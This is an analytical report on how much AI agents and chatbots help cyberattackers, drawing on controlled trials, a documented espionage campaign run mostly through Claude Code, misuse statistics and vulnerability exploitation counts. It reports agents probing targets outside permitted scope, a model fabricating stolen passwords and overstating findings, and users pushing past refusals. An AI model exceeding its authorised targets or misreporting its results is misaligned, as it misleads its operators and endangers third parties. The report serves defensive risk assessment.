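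On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. This is good evidence that the 2025 models didn't make these attacks easy, but it is little help in judging smaller gains, because AI could have brought many people much closer to finishing without changing the completion rate.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some of the basic skills or motivation to get started. If novices still get stuck at a later step, onboarding uplift produces more attempts but few extra successes.

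Half of the participants with AI also ran into refusals from the models, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with safeguards, and an attacker using a model without them might have gained more.

A biology trial shows how progress on separate steps can fail to change the final result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together model a procedure for producing a virus. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core procedure, compared with five (6.6%) in the group that had only the internet. With so few completions, the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubles the completion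 rate, or that it cuts it by three-quarters. Still, reporting only the 22 steps would have given a much more alarming impression than reporting only completion.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND's result went out of date quickly. In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved every one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions to the agent and intervened only when a process got stuck.

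In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same machine, so not every success was from a clean start. The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now carry out these attacks. That seems likely, but they operated the agent themselves and didn't test the claim with novices.

If they are right, the chatbot trial measured something that matters less now. A chatbot can help a novice with one step and leave them stuck at the next, but an agent that does every step removes all the bottlenecks in the chain at once. The novice would still have to get access to the agent, get past its safeguards and find a target as poorly defended as the ones in the challenges.

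### Getting past one barrier

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that gave people an agent instead of a chatbot. The researchers recruited 40 people and matched them in pairs, mainly by their penetration testing experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, and the other had no AI. Each had eight hours to find weaknesses in a simulated network in which only the outer part was reachable from the internet. The researchers also ran the agent once without a person.

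| Result | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a foothold in the outer network | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Yes |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Weaknesses found, on average | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Score, weighted by severity | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Actions outside the permitted targets, on average | 0.4 | 25 | 73 |

This is the clearest public evidence of AI relieving a bottleneck for people. Everyone got into the outer network, so AI couldn't have improved that result. Only three of the 20 people without AI got from there to the internal network, compared with 13 of the 20 with it. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, but with 20 people in each group, the true uplift could be anywhere from about 20 to 70 percentage points.

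Once people had reached the internal network, AI made little visible difference to how far they spread. Those without AI found weaknesses on an average of 8.0 machines or other assets, and those with AI on 7.8. But the three who got in without AI were probably among the most skilled, so AI may have helped 13 testers of more ordinary skill match them.

The agent alone scored higher than the average person in either group but never reached the internal network. Judging by the score alone, adding a person would seem to have made the agent slightly worse. Yu and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that people and AI can achieve together what neither easily achieves alone. But one failed run is compatible with almost any success rate, and far stronger models completed Zero Energy without human help.

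The participants stepped in 1,131 times, and nearly half the time they told the agent what to do next. The largest share of interventions came after the first foothold, the part of the attack where the unaided agent failed. This is consistent with people supplying the direction the agent lacked, although they may have intervened more there because there was more to do.

AI also made people more likely to probe targets outside the permitted area. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI did so, compared with two of the 20 without it. Four people did most of this probing. A criminal doesn't care about permission, but needless probing could give an intruder away. Nobody was defending this network, so the trial didn't test that risk.

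Defenders may gain from AI too. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) found in a study with 58 people that AI help led them to raise fewer false alarms when looking for phishing emails and to miss fewer attacks when looking for intrusions. The uplift AI gives an attacker against an unattended target could therefore shrink when people with AI are defending that target.

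### A campaign run mostly by AI

Evidence from real attacks avoids the problem of unattended targets, but it has no control group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented case. In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

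Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from reconnaissance to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. They also decided whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

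If people had previously done all of this work, cutting their share to 10–20% would let the same staff run five to ten times as many attacks, a very large uplift in volume. The reduction in human work doesn't show that AI raised the success rate, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without AI.

Claude's mistakes also reduced the savings. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or to have discovered information that was already public. The operators had to check its claims, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. When an agent works this quickly, checking can become the slowest step.

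PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes scepticism among security experts about the headline figure. Some caution is justified because Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. Its estimate of the human share must omit or guess at any work the group did elsewhere. If the group spent months preparing its software and choosing targets, AI's share of the whole operation would be smaller.

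### Coordination and the number of techniques

Anthropic later compared this group with other people who had misused its models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the activity of 832 banned accounts to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The accounts covered all 14 tactics between March 2025 and March 2026, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

The espionage group used 30 techniques. Dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts used more. According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next without waiting for a person. ATT&CK has no category for this kind of coordination, so a count of techniques doesn't measure it.

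This fits the results from the ranges, where models that did well on separate tasks often failed to combine them, but the conclusion is drawn from one group. Anthropic gave that group the maximum risk score of 100 on a scale it designed itself, which adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The score measures how much an account should worry defenders and doesn't predict whether its attacks will succeed.

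Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About two-thirds used it to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for all accounts.

These numbers don't establish that AI helps most with preparation, even though Google's experts had estimated that more than half of an attack's cost comes before delivery. Few attackers may get far enough to need lateral movement, they may already have tools for it, or Claude may have been bad at it. Like Google's 12,000 attempts, the data record what people asked for, which may not be what was holding them back.

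The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail to map, and those may not be typical even of the accounts Anthropic banned.

### A five-step weakness for under £150

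*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published by AISI in July 2026, describes two weeks in which AISI engineers used models to look for security mistakes in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access.

One model found a way to reach other users' data by combining five steps, for less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Nobody had planted the weakness, so this is stronger evidence about real systems than a success on The Last Ones, although it concerns only one system.

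The £150 covers the model's computing costs but not the engineers' time. The method that looked cheapest, simply asking a model to review the source code, took the most human time of the three they tried. It produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had to sort through them. Because the AI had made it cheap to find possible flaws, checking them became the bottleneck in cost.

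A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other users' credentials. A company with only the basic system might never have known about a similar attack.

### Was finding flaws the bottleneck?

If a shortage of known software flaws had been holding attackers back, AI should have relieved it by now. According to VulnCheck figures from November 2026, more than twice as many flaws had been recorded that year as in all of 2025, and attackers had exploited about 1.4% of them.

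The number of exploited flaws can grow even if the share stays steady. If attackers exploit 1.4% of published flaws, that is 560 out of 40,000, or 1,120 out of 80,000. Over the longer term, the share has fallen, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, calculates it for VulnCheck by dividing the number of flaws newly known to be exploited, whatever their age, by the number published in the same period.

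Other organisations keep their own counts. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) gives figures from Cisco's Talos unit, which used the US government's list of exploited flaws. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) gives Google's figures.

| Count | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
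| Talos, October 2026 against a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google, January to August 2026 | Monthly total up from 5,045 to 10,740 | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |

Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, which would come to about 210 over a full year, or two-thirds more than in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts Google's increase at almost 100%, perhaps because it compares the count with the same months of 2025. The organisations disagree about how fast exploitation is growing. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in six months, several times Google's rate, so the estimate depends heavily on what each organisation looks for.

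A shortage of published flaws probably wasn't the main bottleneck for attackers who rely on them, because they already had far more than they used. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers exploited only 422 of that year's more than 40,000 new flaws. Garrity also found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with earlier figures, even though there were many more to choose from.

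The flaws that AI found don't seem unusually useful to attackers either. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery. Most of these flaws became public because somebody reported them so that the maker could fix them, unlike flaws that an attacker finds and keeps secret.

The role of secret flaws is harder to judge. About 23% of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026 were attacked on or before the day they were published, down from 29% in 2025. These percentages work out to about 116 flaws in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of 128 per half-year in 2025, when VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list. The counts show no surge, but they include only attacks that somebody noticed. Finding an unknown flaw may still be the bottleneck for a group trying to get into one very well-defended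 network.

AI may be helping more with the next step, turning a published flaw into a working attack. Google attributes the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly exploiting known flaws. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. Part of that fall could reflect the surge in new flaws, since a list with more recent flaws tends to have a lower median age.

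It is also too early to be sure, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. Some flaws published in 2026 will appear on the exploited lists later.

None of these figures measures the number of successful attacks. A flaw is listed once, whether attackers use it against one company or 10,000, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password instead of exploiting a software flaw isn't counted. The number of exploited flaws could therefore stay the same while the number of victims doubled.

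### Bottlenecks outside the computer

Criminals also have to turn their access into money. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied how this works for spam advertising pills, fake watches and pirated software. Most efforts to stop spam focused on filtering the emails, but the researchers traced the whole business, using three months of data containing nearly a billion web links. They also made more than 100 purchases to see where the money went.

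One advertisement for Viagra came from a network of hijacked computers and led to a shop hosted in Brazil, with a web address registered in Russia. The payment page was in Turkey, the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan and the pills arrived from India. The sellers could replace many of these services fairly easily, but not the banks. A handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

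Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reports that three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for 95% of spam. It adds that spammers rarely changed banks because switching was expensive, but that closing the three was unlikely to end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

The banks were a bottleneck because nearly every sale went through them. A bank that stopped taking the payments could have hurt the business more than another improvement in spam filters.

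A technical test would miss this kind of bottleneck. Ransomware has a similar one, as SaferAI's estimates suggest that most victims refuse to pay. An agent that could break into twice as many companies wouldn't necessarily double a gang's income if the gang had too few people to negotiate with the victims or no safe way to move the money.

### Attacks that nobody records

Incident records can point to the wrong bottleneck because they leave out most failures. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, 900 fail to get in, and 20 of the remaining 100 fail later. Getting in is by far the hardest step. But a firm that investigates break-ins sees only the 100 attempts that got in, so every failure in its records happened at a later step.

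Undetected attacks distort the records in another way. Suppose there are 100 intrusions with AI and 100 without. Defenders notice 60 of the first group, because the agents probe so many targets, but only 20 of the second. AI would then appear in 75% of recorded intrusions, when the true figure is 50%. If AI instead made intruders harder to notice, the records would understate its role, and a fall in reported incidents could mean that more intrusions were going unnoticed.

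AI companies can see failed attempts that victims never notice, but they often can't tell whether an attack worked, and they know only about the accounts they catch. Victims and the firms they hire know more about the outcome but may be unable to tell whether the intruder used AI. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and security teams build a shared database that links AI misuse to malicious activity. This would help connect attempts with outcomes, but it would still miss attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers.
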